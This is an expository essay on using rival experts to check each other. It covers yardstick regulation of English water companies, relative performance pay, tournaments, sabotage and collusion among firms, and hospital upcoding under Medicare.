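# Using rival experts to check each other: yardstick competition, opposing witnesses and collusion

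## What several experts can reveal that one cannot

Anyone who hires an expert knows less about the work than the expert does. Economists call the party that employs or oversees the expert the principal, and they usually call the expert the agent. Here, "expert" means anyone whose knowledge or effort the principal cannot observe directly, whether a firm, a worker, a witness in court or an AI system. An old remedy is to use more than one expert and compare their results, check their reports against each other, or let one contest what another says. Economists have studied these methods mainly in pay schemes and the regulation of utilities, and lawyers know them from trials with opposing expert witnesses. AI researchers have taken them up more recently as ways to oversee AI systems. The methods can fail because the experts collude or because they make the same mistakes without colluding.

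### A regulator and one water company

Water supply is a natural monopoly, since nobody would lay a second set of mains beside the first. In England and Wales, sixteen regional companies hold monopolies, and every five years the regulator, Ofwat, decides how much revenue each may collect. If a company rejects Ofwat's decision, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes a new one. The CMA describes this system in *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026).

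In a simplified case, one regulator oversees one water company, A. Company A tells the regulator that each cubic metre of water costs £1.20 to deliver and that this cost is unavoidable. The regulator wants to allow no more than the company needs, but if the regulator allows too little, the company cannot maintain its pipes.

The regulator doesn't know what the region costs to serve, which the company knows from its soil, pipes and treatment works (hidden knowledge), or how hard the managers work to keep costs down (hidden effort). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Jean Tirole* (2014), sets out the standard model, which Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1986. In this model, the company's cost is C = β − e, where β is what the region would cost to serve without any special effort and e is the saving from effort. The regulator sees C but not β or e, so a cost of £1.20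 could come from a difficult region run well (£1.40 less 20 pence) or an easy region run lazily (£1.20 less nothing).

Managers have no reason to save if the regulator reimburses their company's costs, but they have a strong one if it fixes a price and lets the company keep whatever it saves. The fixed price must be high enough for a company in a difficult region to survive, though, so a company in an easy region will keep the difference as an information rent, which is what an expert earns only because the principal does not know what the expert knows.

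Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, calculate the rent in a simple case where effort plays no part and the cost is either low or high. Suppose the cost is either £1.00 or £1.20 per cubic metre, and customers buy 100 million cubic metres at a price of £1.20. A low-cost company that claims to have high costs gains 20 pence on every cubic metre, or £20 million in total. The regulator has to leave it at least that much to get an honest report. The rent is Δc × Q(p<sub>H</sub>), the cost difference times the quantity sold at the price set for a high-cost company.

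The formula also contains a way to shrink the rent. If the regulator raises the price for a company that claims high costs, customers buy less, and a company that exaggerates has fewer units on which to profit. (The regulator lowers its fixed payment to the company at the same time, so that a company whose costs really are high still only breaks even.) The best price for the regulator is

p<sub>H</sub> = c<sub>H</sub> + [φ / (1 − φ)] (1 − α) Δc

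where c<sub>H</sub> is the high cost, φ is the probability that the company's cost is low, and α, between zero and one, is how much the regulator values a pound of company profit against a pound in customers' hands. With φ and α both at one half, the price comes to £1.30. If customers then buy 90 million cubic metres, the rent falls to £18 million. In a region that really is expensive, though, customers now pay 10 pence above cost as protection against a lie that nobody told.

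Anything that reduces the regulator's uncertainty reduces this kind of waste. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives two examples: auctioning the right to hold the monopoly, and comparing the company with others like it.

### Adding a second company

Suppose company B serves a neighbouring region with similar soil and pipes of similar age, and delivers water for £1.00. Company A must now explain why its costs differ from B's, which is a narrower claim, and easier to test, than saying its costs are unavoidable. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, turned this idea into a rule under which the price a company receives depends on the costs of identical companies.

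The comparison works only if the two companies' circumstances have something in common. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) model two agents, A and B, who each produce a good or a bad result. A number, γ, measures how much more often their results match than they would by chance. When γ is zero, B's result reveals nothing about A's effort, and the principal can ignore it. When γ is positive, a good result from A alone is stronger evidence of A's effort than good results from both, because conditions may simply have been easy if both did well.

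A dispute between Anglian Water and its regulator, Ofwat, followed this pattern. Anglian said that keeping leakage low made its costs higher than the industry benchmarks allowed for. Ofwat answered in *Expenditure allowances cost adjustment claims* (2025) that Bristol Water and SES Water had similarly low leakage per property and spent less on it per property. Anglian's spending per property was the fifth highest in the industry.

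Companies differ, so much of the work of comparing them consists of arguing about how comparable they are. Armstrong and Sappington point out that a regulator that misjudges the differences will put some firms in financial difficulty and give others large rents. According to Ofwat's *PR24 redeterminations expenditure allowances* (2025), the regulator adjusts a company's benchmark when the company has compelling evidence of unique circumstances that raise its efficient costs. Its adjustments to the benchmarks for routine spending, together with allowances for pressures on the whole sector, came to £3.9 billion in the 2024 price review, up from £0.3 billion in the 2019 review.

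Even when the regulator cannot see costs and must rely on what companies report, a second company helps. Each company knows its own cost and, if the two regions are alike, knows that its neighbour's cost is probably similar. The regulator can announce that a company claiming high costs will be rewarded if its neighbour also claims high costs and penalised if its neighbour claims low ones. A low-cost company that exaggerates then runs a greater risk of the penalty than a high-cost company that tells the truth, because the low-cost company's neighbour is more likely to have low costs too and to report them.

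Armstrong and Sappington show that honest reporting by both companies is a Nash equilibrium under such a scheme. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. A scheme can have more than one such equilibrium. If B will claim high costs whatever its true costs are, A runs no risk in doing the same, so the two can settle into an equilibrium in which both exaggerate.

The companies have time to find a way to collude, because regulators review them repeatedly. In a repeated game, the same parties play over and over, and each can respond to what the others did before. The prospect of later punishment can then sustain behaviour that would be unprofitable in a single round. The same survey gives the example of a regulator that is tempted to cut prices once a company has spent its money on pipes. A company that builds its network gradually can hold the regulator to its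 word, because it can stop building if the regulator breaks it. Neighbouring companies could in principle use the same kind of threat to keep each other's claims high.

The regulator cannot settle everything with numbers, and may gain more by letting someone with inside knowledge challenge company A's claims. Company B's engineers, for example, can tell which of A's excuses are technically plausible. In the leakage dispute, Ofwat challenged Anglian's claims before the CMA, which had much less experience of the industry's costs. Anglian had evidence that each further cut in leakage cost it more than the last. Ofwat largely accepted this, but argued that what mattered was whether the total allowance was big enough. It then quoted an earlier submission in which Anglian itself had attributed initial leakage levels largely to regional conditions outside a company's control. If that is right, Anglian's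 low leakage may owe as much to its region as to expensive effort. Ofwat had a reason to look for that passage because it was Anglian's opponent, and a judge working alone might never have found it.

The CMA wrote that it was aware the companies had an incentive to pick out the points on which Ofwat had decided against them. It also took evidence from more than fifty third parties, including water companies that had accepted Ofwat's decisions. The five companies in dispute had asked for £2.7 billion in extra revenue, and the CMA gave them £463 million, or 17%. It allowed three claims for special circumstances, but not the leakage claim.

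One of those three was a claim that Ofwat had refused. Anglian wanted to replace the underground boxes that house customers' meters, at £649 each. Ofwat compared this with an average of about £443 for replacing a box and a meter in one job, based on figures from four companies, including Anglian. Ofwat also doubted that Anglian needed to replace so many boxes. The CMA still allowed the claim. The price gap was a good reason to ask Anglian questions, but it could not show whether the boxes needed replacing.

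### What it means when experts agree

When experts disagree, the principal at least knows where to look. But if companies A and B both report a cost of £1.20, the regulator can't tell from the figures alone whether both are right, both have made the same error, or they have coordinated. They might make the same error because they hired the same consultants, whose model overstates how fast pipes wear out. They might coordinate through a secret agreement or a habit that developed over several price reviews.

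Collecting more reports does not by itself help, because ten matching figures fit all of these explanations as well as two do. Agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the experts would have disagreed if the claim were false. Suppose two experts each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred, so their agreement is strong evidence. If the second always errs exactly where the first does, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the second opinion adds nothing. Collusion can be worse still, because the experts can choose which false answer to give.

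The remedies differ too, because penalties and rewards may break up a scheme of coordinated lies but do little about a mistake neither expert is aware of making.

### Two kinds of correlation

Experts whose results move together are useful to the principal in one way and dangerous in another, and the two are easy to confuse because the word "correlation" covers both.

Consider correlation in circumstances first. Write company A's cost as s + a and company B's as s + b. Here s stands for everything that affects both alike, such as a drought or the price of energy, and a and b are what each company adds through its own slackness. Subtract one cost from the other and s disappears, leaving a − b. A regulator that wants to know whether A is slack relative to B needs exactly this number. The larger the part that shared circumstances play in costs, the more the comparison clears away. (It does not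 reveal whether both companies are slack to the same degree.)

Suppose the regulator now asks both companies what it costs to keep a kilometre of a standard type of main in good condition. The true figure is t, company A reports t + u and company B reports t + v, where u and v are their errors. If the errors are independent, the gap between the reports gives the regulator some idea of how large they are, and the average of the two will tend to be nearer the truth than either report. If u and v are the same, the reports match however large the error is. Subtracting one report from the other cancels the shared error, just as subtracting one company's costs from the other's cancelled the effect of the drought. The regulator can see that the two reports move together, but cannot tell from the reports alone whether the truth or a shared error explains this.

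Water regulation may have a problem of this sort. Ofwat sets allowances for routine spending largely by comparing what companies have spent, over time and against each other. If all sixteen companies had put off replacing old pipes, each would look normal beside the rest, and the benchmark would be too low for all of them. It is unclear whether this has happened. The CMA found "a lack of robust evidence" about the condition of the companies' assets and how much investment they need, and it agreed with the government that the assets urgently need to be assessed.

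That evidence has to come from outside the group, in this case from people who examine the pipes, because further comparison among the same sixteen companies could not supply it. In *Reforming the water sector* (November 2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee asked for clear inspection standards and sufficient verification of the data that the companies supply.

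## Paying experts by comparison with their peers

An employer can pay or judge an expert by comparing their results with those of peers, which economists call relative performance evaluation. The comparison removes the effect of conditions the experts share, just as comparing two water companies' costs removes the effect of a drought that hit both. This method rests on a general rule about what information belongs in a contract.

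### The informativeness principle

Pay that depends on results gives an expert a reason to work, but it also exposes the expert to luck. A sales manager on commission earns less in a recession through no fault of her own. If she dislikes risk, she will want a higher average income to make up for it, which her employer will have to pay. Fixed pay would remove the risk, but it would also remove her reason to work.

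Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when extra information improves this trade-off. According to his informativeness principle, a further signal is worth putting in the contract if and only if it reveals something about the expert's effort that the result does not already reveal. Write e for effort, x for the result and y for the further signal. Then y is useless when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x)

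because, for a principal who knows x, the chance of seeing any particular y is the same whatever the expert did. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the example of burglary insurance. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed sum for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss in full, since the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the locks.

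A signal can be useful even if it is very noisy, or if it doesn't measure effort at all but shows how lucky the expert was. A peer's result usually shows this. For example, subtracting a peer's sales, which move with the same market, from a manager's sales leaves a fairer measure of her work. This seems to break the accounting rule that managers should answer only for what they can control, but Holmström replies that the manager's own sales already depend on the state of the market, which she doesn't control either.

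The principle also limits when comparison is useful. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition among agents is useful only for extracting information: "Competition per se is worthless." If two experts' luck is unrelated, competition makes each one's pay depend on the other's luck and gains the principal nothing. This conclusion assumes that people care only about money and effort. Fleckinger and colleagues note that for people who also care about status, relative pay can strengthen the motive to work.

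### How much the peer's result should count

Suppose experts A and B produce

x<sub>A</sub> = e<sub>A</sub> + s + n<sub>A</sub> and x<sub>B</sub> = e<sub>B</sub> + s + n<sub>B</sub>

where s is again whatever affects both alike, the common shock, and n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are each expert's individual luck. All three are independent. Let s have a variance of 4 and each n a variance of 1. Each expert's output then has a variance of 5. The two outputs share only s, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation, r, is 4/5, or 0.8.

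The principal bases A's pay on x<sub>A</sub> − k x<sub>B</sub> and has to choose k. A larger k removes more of the common shock but brings more of B's individual luck into A's pay:

| k | Left of the common shock, 4(1 − k)² | A's own luck | B's luck, k² | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

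In general, if each output has variance V, the adjusted measure has variance V(1 + k² − 2kr). This is smallest when k = r, where its derivative with respect to k, V(2k − 2r), is zero. The variance is then V(1 − r²), here 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. Subtracting all of B's output would be slightly worse, because the last fifth of the subtraction adds more variance from B's luck than it removes from the common shock. Extra peers help because their individual luck averages out. With ten peers, the lowest achievable variance is about 1.1, close to the variance of 1 that comes from A's own luck and can't be removed.

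A more precise measure lets the principal tie pay more closely to it. In the standard model in Holmström's lecture, the best share of each extra pound of output to give the expert is

β = 1 / (1 + λcV)

where λ is how strongly the expert dislikes risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and V is the variance of the performance measure. Cabezon, Hoberg and Neretina (2026), in *Trade Associations and Shared Industry Governance*, derive the same formula for pay with a peer comparison, using the variance that remains after the subtraction. Take λc = 1. If the principal looks at A alone, β is 1/6, so A keeps 17 pence of each extra pound. With the comparison, β is 1/2.8, or 36 pence. Effort in this model is proportional to β, so it more than doubles.

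A's pay is now a fixed sum, plus 0.36 times A's output, minus 0.29 times B's. The fixed sum covers the average deduction. A's pay has become riskier, with its variance, β²V, rising from 0.14 to 0.23, because the comparison makes incentives cheaper to provide and the principal therefore provides stronger ones. The gain depends on the expert's attitude to risk. An expert who does not mind risk could keep the whole of each extra pound with or without a comparison.

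Even then, comparison can save the principal money if the expert has no wealth to forfeit when things go badly. Fleckinger and colleagues analyse this case. As an illustration, suppose effort costs each expert £1,000 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. If the principal rewards A for A's own success, the smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is £3,333, and the expected payment is £2,000, twice what the effort costs A. Now suppose a common shock makes joint success and joint failure each 10 percentage points more likely than if the results were independent (γ = 0.1), and the principal pays A only when A succeeds and B fails. If B works, that outcome occurs 14% of the time when A works and 2% of the time when A does not. The bonus has to rise to £8,333, but the principal pays it only 14% of the time when both work, so the expected payment falls to £1,167.

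### Tournaments

Many employers only rank people and give the best a prize, often a promotion. Lazear and Rosen started the economic study of such tournaments in 1981 with a model of two agents. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) extended the analysis to any number of agents.

A tournament completely removes the effect of the common shock s on pay. If s raises everybody's output by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, so the principal can design the prizes without knowing how much s varies. But a tournament also makes each expert's pay depend on the rivals' individual luck, and it ignores how far ahead the winner was.

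Green and Stokey prove that without a common shock, individual contracts are always better than tournaments. The principal can replace any tournament with a contract that pays for each level of output the average prize it would have won. The agents have the same incentive to work but no longer gamble on their rivals' luck, so the principal can pay risk-averse agents less. If the common shock is variable enough, tournaments are better. Output is then such a poor guide to effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage with no incentive, while the tournament works as well as before. Tournaments are also better when there are enough agents. An agent's rank among a thousand is a very accurate guide to their output net of the common shock, so the principal does nearly as well as if the shock were visible.

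In the two-expert example above, subtracting all of B's output works better than subtracting none of it whenever r is above one half, which is when the common shock varies more than individual luck does. This is a rough guide to when a contest between two people makes sense, though a tournament also ignores the margin of victory.

Tournaments can also protect agents from the principal. An employer who has promised a bonus for good work gains by calling the work poor. Fleckinger and colleagues point out that an employer who has promised a single prize must pay it to somebody, and so has less to gain from unfair assessments. They also consider an assessor who sometimes mistakes joint failure for joint success. This mistake doesn't affect a tournament, but it makes paying each expert individually wasteful. With the probabilities in the bonus example, a tournament is cheaper only if the assessor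 makes this mistake in more than 61% of joint failures. That is a lot of error, so the case for tournaments is stronger when agents dislike risk.

Comparing people with their peers is less reliable in small groups. McEntire (2025), in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, simulated a company that places 994 engineers at random in teams of seven, ranks them within each team, dismisses the bottom 15% and promotes the top 15%. The error rate was 32%, because some teams happened to be stronger than others. Random selection would produce more errors than that, so McEntire overstates the case in calling such outcomes indistinguishable from random allocation. But the simulation illustrates why a manager with seven staff can take little reassurance from Green and Stokey's result for large groups.

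### When to reward experts jointly

The principal should subtract the peer's result only when the correlation is positive. Suppose two repair crews cover neighbouring coasts, and each winter's storms hit one coast or the other. If crew B had an easy year, crew A probably had a hard one. The rule k = r still holds, but r is now negative, so the principal should add part of B's result to A's. Fleckinger and colleagues also find that joint rewards are best in their model when the correlation is negative.

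Joint rewards also suit complementary work, in which one expert's effort makes the other's success more likely. If retailers A and B sell products that customers buy together, each one's promotion brings in customers for both. B's success is then partly evidence that A worked, but A would earn less because of it under relative pay. If they sell the same product, A's effort takes customers from B, so B's poor sales are partly evidence that A worked, and relative pay is more suitable.

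A joint reward has its own weakness. If B isn't working, A may find that working alone is not worth the trouble, so the pair can settle into an equilibrium in which neither does. (Joint rewards also bear on secret agreements between experts, since experts gain less by conspiring against a scheme that already pays them to help each other.)

Cabezon and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole companies. Firms in a trade association often work on things that benefit the whole industry, such as technical standards or lobbying. A chief executive whose pay falls when other members do well has little reason to join in. In their model, the best contract rewards other members' results as strongly as the firm's own, but still subtracts the results of firms outside the association. They examined about 150,000 yearly records of US executives' pay from 1999 to 2023 and found that pay rose with the share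 returns of fellow members and fell with those of non-members. *There is value in collaboration*, an ECGI summary of the work, reports that each additional membership goes with 17% less use of relative evaluation.

Because firms choose whether to join associations, the authors predicted each firm's membership from that of firms in other industries that were nearby or had connected directors. They concede that this does not fully establish causation. They also leave open whether the members' joint gains come from efficiency or from weaker competition. A contract that rewards an executive for rivals' success would encourage price-fixing just as much as common standards.

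### How much luck boards remove from executives' pay

Chief executives are an obvious group to compare because their companies face the same recessions and fuel prices. For decades, researchers found that companies based executives' pay on comparisons with peers much less than the theory recommends, but Strategic Finance's *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluations* reports that the share of companies using such comparisons for top managers has risen from about 20% to 65% since 2006. Equilar's *Executive Incentive Plans* (2026) finds that 70.4% of chief executives' long-term plans at 500 large US companies use relative total shareholder return, which compares a company's share price gains plus dividends with those of other companies.

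These figures overstate how much luck the contracts remove. *2025 Top 250 Report* (Cohen, Kohn and Chiu, 2025) found that some large companies now use relative return only to adjust awards that depend mainly on other measures, which weakens its effect. Many of the awards also consist of shares. *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (Colucci, 2025) found relative return in 58% of performance share awards to S&P 500 chief executives. In these awards, the comparison helps determine how many shares the executive receives, but a rising market still makes each share worth more.

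Researchers have also looked at total pay, regardless of contract terms. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, found that chief executives' pay rose with oil prices and industry returns, which the executives didn't control. One reading is that executives with weak boards raise their own pay when money is plentiful. Another is that a company may have to pay more in a boom to stop rivals hiring its managers away. Holmström also warns that removing all oil price effects from an oil executive's pay would distort investment, because responding to the price is part of the job. Hummels, Munch and Zhang (2026), in *Using Global Shocks to Understand the Level and Structure of Executive Compensation*, support this with Danish data, in which abler chief executives lost less from bad trade shocks and gained more from good ones.

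A change in US tax law in 2017 allowed a cleaner test. Some companies had set aside $350,000 for tax on each million dollars of past profit. When the rate fell, they needed much less, and the difference appeared as a one-off profit. Other companies recorded losses because the future tax deductions they had expected were now worth less. These gains and losses came from old transactions and did not affect future profits, so the innocent explanations do not apply. In London Business School's *Are CEOs rewarded for luck?*, Lakshmanan Shivakumar describes a study of 2,081 firms that he carried out with two colleagues. Chief executives' pay rose 8.3%, or about $330,000, more at firms in the top quarter of gains than at those in the bottom quarter. Losses did not reduce pay. The extra money came through discretionary pay, mainly at firms with weak boards or little outside scrutiny.

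That is good evidence that some boards reward pure luck. Keller and Olney (2020), in *Globalization and Executive Compensation*, similarly found that lucky export growth mainly raised the discretionary pay of powerful executives at badly governed firms. Boards may still follow the informativeness principle to some extent. Wu, Ieong and Thomas (2025), in *Exposures to Common Shocks Along Supply Chains and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found relative pay more often in industries near the centre or the start of supply chains, and they interpret this as boards filtering out the shocks that come with those positions. Boards seem to use comparisons roughly where the theory suggests, but keep enough discretion to undo part of the effect.

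### Sabotage

In the worked example, A earns 36 pence for each extra pound of A's own output and 29 pence for each pound that B loses. Harming B therefore pays A about four-fifths as much as working does. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. They report that most sabotage targets the most able contestant, and that the possibility of sabotage makes people work less.

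Executives can sabotage their peers by publishing true information. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans (2024), in *Relative performance evaluation and strategic peer-harming disclosures*, found that firms with relative pay routinely release information that lowers their peers' share prices, and sometimes name the peers. They tend to pick the peers whose losses would benefit their own chief executive most. The prices do not recover, which suggests that the information is accurate, and investors may well benefit from it. But Martin and Timmermans (2025), in *Disclosure Costs of Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that firms with relative pay also issue fewer forecasts about themselves and black out more of their official filings, apparently to avoid helping competitors. A principal who sets experts against each other may therefore learn more about each expert's weaknesses from the others,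 but less from the expert.

The danger is clearer when rivals judge each other's work. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, examined 38 million peer ratings from 511 contests. They estimate that sabotage and self-promotion may have influenced the outcome of up to 12% of the contests, and 25% of the close ones.

Fear of sabotage may be one reason firms avoid relative pay. VoxEU's *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion* describes a study of price-fixing cartels, whose members have agreed not to compete with each other. Firms in cartels were more likely to adopt relative pay, but adopting it did not make a firm more likely to join a cartel. The researchers conclude that collusion made relative pay safe to use by removing the opportunity for sabotage.

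A principal can get the same protection without a cartel by choosing peers who face the same shocks but cannot affect each other's results. Regional water companies come close to this, since none can take another's customers.

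## Setting one utility's price by the costs of others

A regulator can set such companies' prices by comparing the companies with each other. Shleifer's rule for doing this is known as yardstick competition. Each company keeps its monopoly, but its earnings depend on whether it can supply water as cheaply as companies elsewhere.

### Why reimbursing costs removes the reason to cut them

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, turned Shleifer's model into an example with simple numbers. Two identical companies, A and B, each serve their own region. At a price of p, customers in each region buy 34 − p/2 units. The managers choose c, the cost of producing one unit. A higher cost makes their lives easier, since they needn't haggle with suppliers or reorganise the work. The model values this slack at 40c − c², which rises until c reaches 20 and then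 falls. A company's payoff is its profit plus the value of the slack:

V = (p − c)(34 − p/2) + 40c − c²

Suppose the regulator sets each company's price equal to its own cost. Profit is then zero whatever the managers do, so their payoff depends only on slack. They let the cost rise to 20, where slack is worth most, and earn 400. If they cut the cost by one, the price would also fall by one, so customers would get the whole saving.

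A fixed price restores the incentive. When the managers cut the cost by one, the company gains one on each of the 34 − p/2 units it sells, and the managers give up about 40 − 2c of slack. The gain and the loss are equal when

c = 3 + p/4

But the regulator has to pick the price. At a price of 20, the managers cut the cost to 8 and earn 544, more than half of it profit. At a price of 2, they cut the cost to 3.5 and lose money on every unit. Price equals cost only at 4. A regulator who knew how much customers would buy and how much managers value slack could calculate that price, but regulators know neither.

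### Letting each company set the other's price

In this example, Shleifer's solution sets A's price equal to B's cost and B's price equal to A's cost. A's cost no longer affects A's price, so A keeps everything it saves, just as it would under a fixed price. A's best cost is 3 + c<sub>B</sub>/4, and B's is 3 + c<sub>A</sub>/4. Both equations hold only when both costs are 4. Both prices are then 4, profit is zero, and each company earns 144, all of it slack.

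The regulator never has to calculate the 4, because it only needs to see what each company spends. If both companies started at a cost of 20 and each kept responding to the other's last cost, their costs would fall to 8, then 5, then 4.25, and so on towards 4.

This outcome is efficient for two reasons. First, customers pay exactly what a unit costs to produce, so they buy every unit worth more to them than its cost. Second, the managers stop cutting costs at the right point. At a price of 4, customers buy 32 units, so cutting the unit cost by one more would save 32, and the managers would lose slack worth 40 − 8 = 32 to them. Any further cut would save less than the managers would lose.

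In Shleifer's original version, a company spends money to bring its costs down, and the regulator has to cover that spending too. Armstrong and Sappington write the rule for any number of firms, n:

p<sub>i</sub> = the average of the other firms' unit costs

T<sub>i</sub> = the average of what the other firms spent on reducing costs

Here p<sub>i</sub> is firm i's price and T<sub>i</sub> is a payment to it from the regulator. Neither depends on anything firm i does, so the firm minimises its total cost. If the firms are identical, this leads to a single symmetric equilibrium, in which they make efficient choices and earn no information rent.

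This result requires that the firms be identical, face no uncertainty and not collude. The regulator must also be prepared to let a company lose money. If A expects a rescue whenever its costs exceed B's, it is in effect being reimbursed for its costs again. When costs are uncertain and firms dislike risk, only part of the price should depend on the comparison, as with relative pay.

Armstrong and Sappington also describe how this kind of pricing can discourage innovation. Suppose A finds a way to detect leaks that lowers its own cost by 2, and B copies it and saves 1. A's price then falls by 1, so A loses half the benefit of its idea because B copied it. A company that expects this will spend less on finding such ideas. If the regulator can't promise to limit its use of the comparison, customers and companies together can end up worse off than if the regulator couldn't compare companies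 at all.

### Averages and best practice

Many regulators would rather announce one price for all companies, based on their average cost. Each company's own cost is then part of its yardstick. In the two-company example, when A cuts its cost by one, its price falls by 0.5. At a cost of 4, A would gain only 16 from the cut instead of 32, while its managers would still lose slack worth 32 to them. The managers therefore let the cost rise. Both companies settle at a cost of 13.1 and earn 353 each. At that cost, a further cut would gain each company about 13.7, the same as the value of the slack its managers would give up.

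The table below compares these rules. Customers' surplus is the most customers would be willing to pay for what they buy, minus what they do pay.

| Price set from | Cost and price | Company's payoff | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other company's cost | 4 | 144 | 1,024 | 1,168 |
| The average of both costs | 13.1 | 353 | 752 | 1,105 |
| The company's own cost | 20 | 400 | 576 | 976 |

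When the price is based on the average instead of the other company's cost, customers in each region lose 272. The company gains 209 of that, and the remaining 63 is wasted. With these numbers, the average rule therefore harms customers more than the economy as a whole.

The harm shrinks as the number of companies grows, because each one's own cost makes up less of the average. With sixteen equal companies, the same formulas give a cost of 5.3. With only two, excluding a company's own cost looks clearly better, provided the companies act independently. (They have more to gain from colluding under that rule, since they start from 144 instead of 353.)

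The effect of a yardstick depends on the companies' relative sizes as well as their number. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, study companies that serve different shares of the market. In their model, customers buy the same amount at any price, the ideal cost is zero and managers would like a cost of 12. If there are two companies, one twice as large as the other, and the regulator weights the average by size, the larger company's cost makes up two thirds of the yardstick. It therefore keeps only a third of what it saves and chooses a cost of 8, while the smaller one keeps two thirds and chooses 4. The price is the weighted average, 6.67. With equal weights, both would choose a cost of 6, which would also be the price.

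A regulator could instead pay every company the cost of the cheapest one, which is known as a best-practice yardstick. This is the toughest rule for companies that lag behind, since their own costs don't affect their price. But the cheapest company still sets its own price, so any cut in its cost lowers its price by the same amount, as under reimbursement.

If both companies have the same cost, neither gains by cutting it, because the price would fall too. Unless that cost is below the efficient level, neither gains by raising it either, because the price would stay the same and the company would have to bear the increase. Every common cost between the efficient level and the level managers prefer is therefore an equilibrium. This range is 0 to 12 in Dijkstra and colleagues' model, and would be 4 to 20 in the example from Potters and colleagues.

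The theory doesn't predict which of these costs the companies will choose. Dijkstra and colleagues expect them to choose the highest, which both companies prefer. In their laboratory experiment, this yardstick produced the highest prices of the four they tested.

According to Potters and colleagues, the Dutch energy regulator compared several yardsticks in 2001 that differed mainly in how much a supplier's own performance affected its target. The regulator concluded that leaving out a supplier's own performance would remove its individual incentive to manipulate the figures, though suppliers as a group would still have one.

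### When companies differ

Suppose B's region is hilly, and pumping adds 4 to the cost of each unit however hard B's managers work. If the regulator ignores the hills, A's price includes B's pumping costs but B's own price doesn't. In the two-company example, A's unit cost is now 5.1 and B's is 8.3, and each sells at the other's cost. A makes a profit of about 96 and B loses about 101, even though B is better run and its unit cost without the pumping would be only 4.3.

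A regulator who can see the hills can allow for them by raising B's price and lowering A's. Shleifer's mechanism extends in this way to firms with observable differences, but the regulator has to know quite a lot about their effects. In this example the correct adjustment is 5.3, more than the pumping cost of 4, because customers in the hilly region buy less at the higher price. Each saving there applies to fewer units, so it is efficient for B's managers to accept a little more slack.

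With more companies, a regulator can estimate the adjustment statistically. Suppose the other companies' costs fit a formula of 80 pence per cubic metre plus 4 pence for every pumping station per 100 kilometres of pipe. A company with ten stations per 100 kilometres should then spend £1.20 per cubic metre. If it spends £1.28, the regulator can treat the extra 8 pence as inefficiency and allow only £1.20.

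This adjustment has two problems. The 8 pence includes the effects of everything the formula leaves out, such as corrosive soil or a bad year, as well as poor management. A company can also sometimes change the characteristic the regulator adjusts for. If an extra pumping station raises the allowance by more than it costs, the company has a reason to build one it doesn't need. The best characteristics to adjust for are ones a company can't alter, such as the height of the hills.

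When the regulator can't observe an important difference between companies, it must again choose between leaving some companies with a rent and driving others into financial trouble. The yardstick still helps, because a company can now profit only from the regulator's ignorance of those differences, and no longer from its ignorance of the company's whole cost.

### Hospitals, grids and railways

Shleifer's real-world example was Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, which used to reimburse hospitals for what they spent. In 1983 it began paying a fixed sum for each hospital stay, based on the average cost across the country for the patient's diagnosis. A hospital that treated a broken hip for less could keep the difference. As hospitals in general became cheaper, the average fell and taxpayers benefited. Because the average covered thousands of hospitals,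 no single one could raise its own payment much by spending more.

The observable difference between hospitals in this scheme is the diagnoses they treat. A hospital that treats many heart attacks receives more money than one that treats many sprained wrists, and the regulator doesn't have to argue with either about why its costs are unusual.

Reimbursement had paid hospitals more for each extra day a patient stayed. The new payments did not, and hospitals began to send patients home sooner. Some of this was the efficiency the scheme was meant to produce. But a hospital also saves money by discharging a patient who isn't ready, leaving relatives or a nursing home to provide the care. Both kinds of early discharge lower the cost per stay, so somebody has to distinguish them by following what happens to patients after they leave.

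Hospitals also record the diagnoses that determine their payments. Suppose Medicare pays $6,000 for pneumonia and $9,000 for pneumonia with a serious complication. A hospital gains $3,000 by finding a complication to record, which is called upcoding. Some of the extra complications will be real ones that doctors hadn't bothered to record before, but others will be exaggerated. If many hospitals exaggerate, milder cases fill the expensive category and its average cost falls, so an honest hospital is paid too little for its truly complicated cases.

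Regulators elsewhere have applied yardsticks to Dutch and Spanish energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses. Dijkstra and colleagues report that efficiency improved or prices fell in several of the countries that tried it, and that others had less success. That is a rather thin basis for a general verdict. (The Dutch competition authority, which regulates the grids, paid for their study, and one of the three researchers worked there.)

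### How Ofwat builds a benchmark

Water regulation in England and Wales relies unusually heavily on comparisons between companies. Ofwat (2022) said in a merger opinion that comparisons determined more than 80% of the companies' costs and about 70% of what customers pay. It argued that foreign companies can't easily replace British ones in these comparisons because their geography and legal requirements are too different.

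In the 2019 price review, Ofwat used statistical models for £38 billion of day-to-day spending on supplying water and treating sewage. The models related each company's past costs to four features of its business:

- its scale, since larger companies cost more in total but may cost less per customer
- how densely people live in its region, since both very sparse and very crowded areas can be expensive to serve
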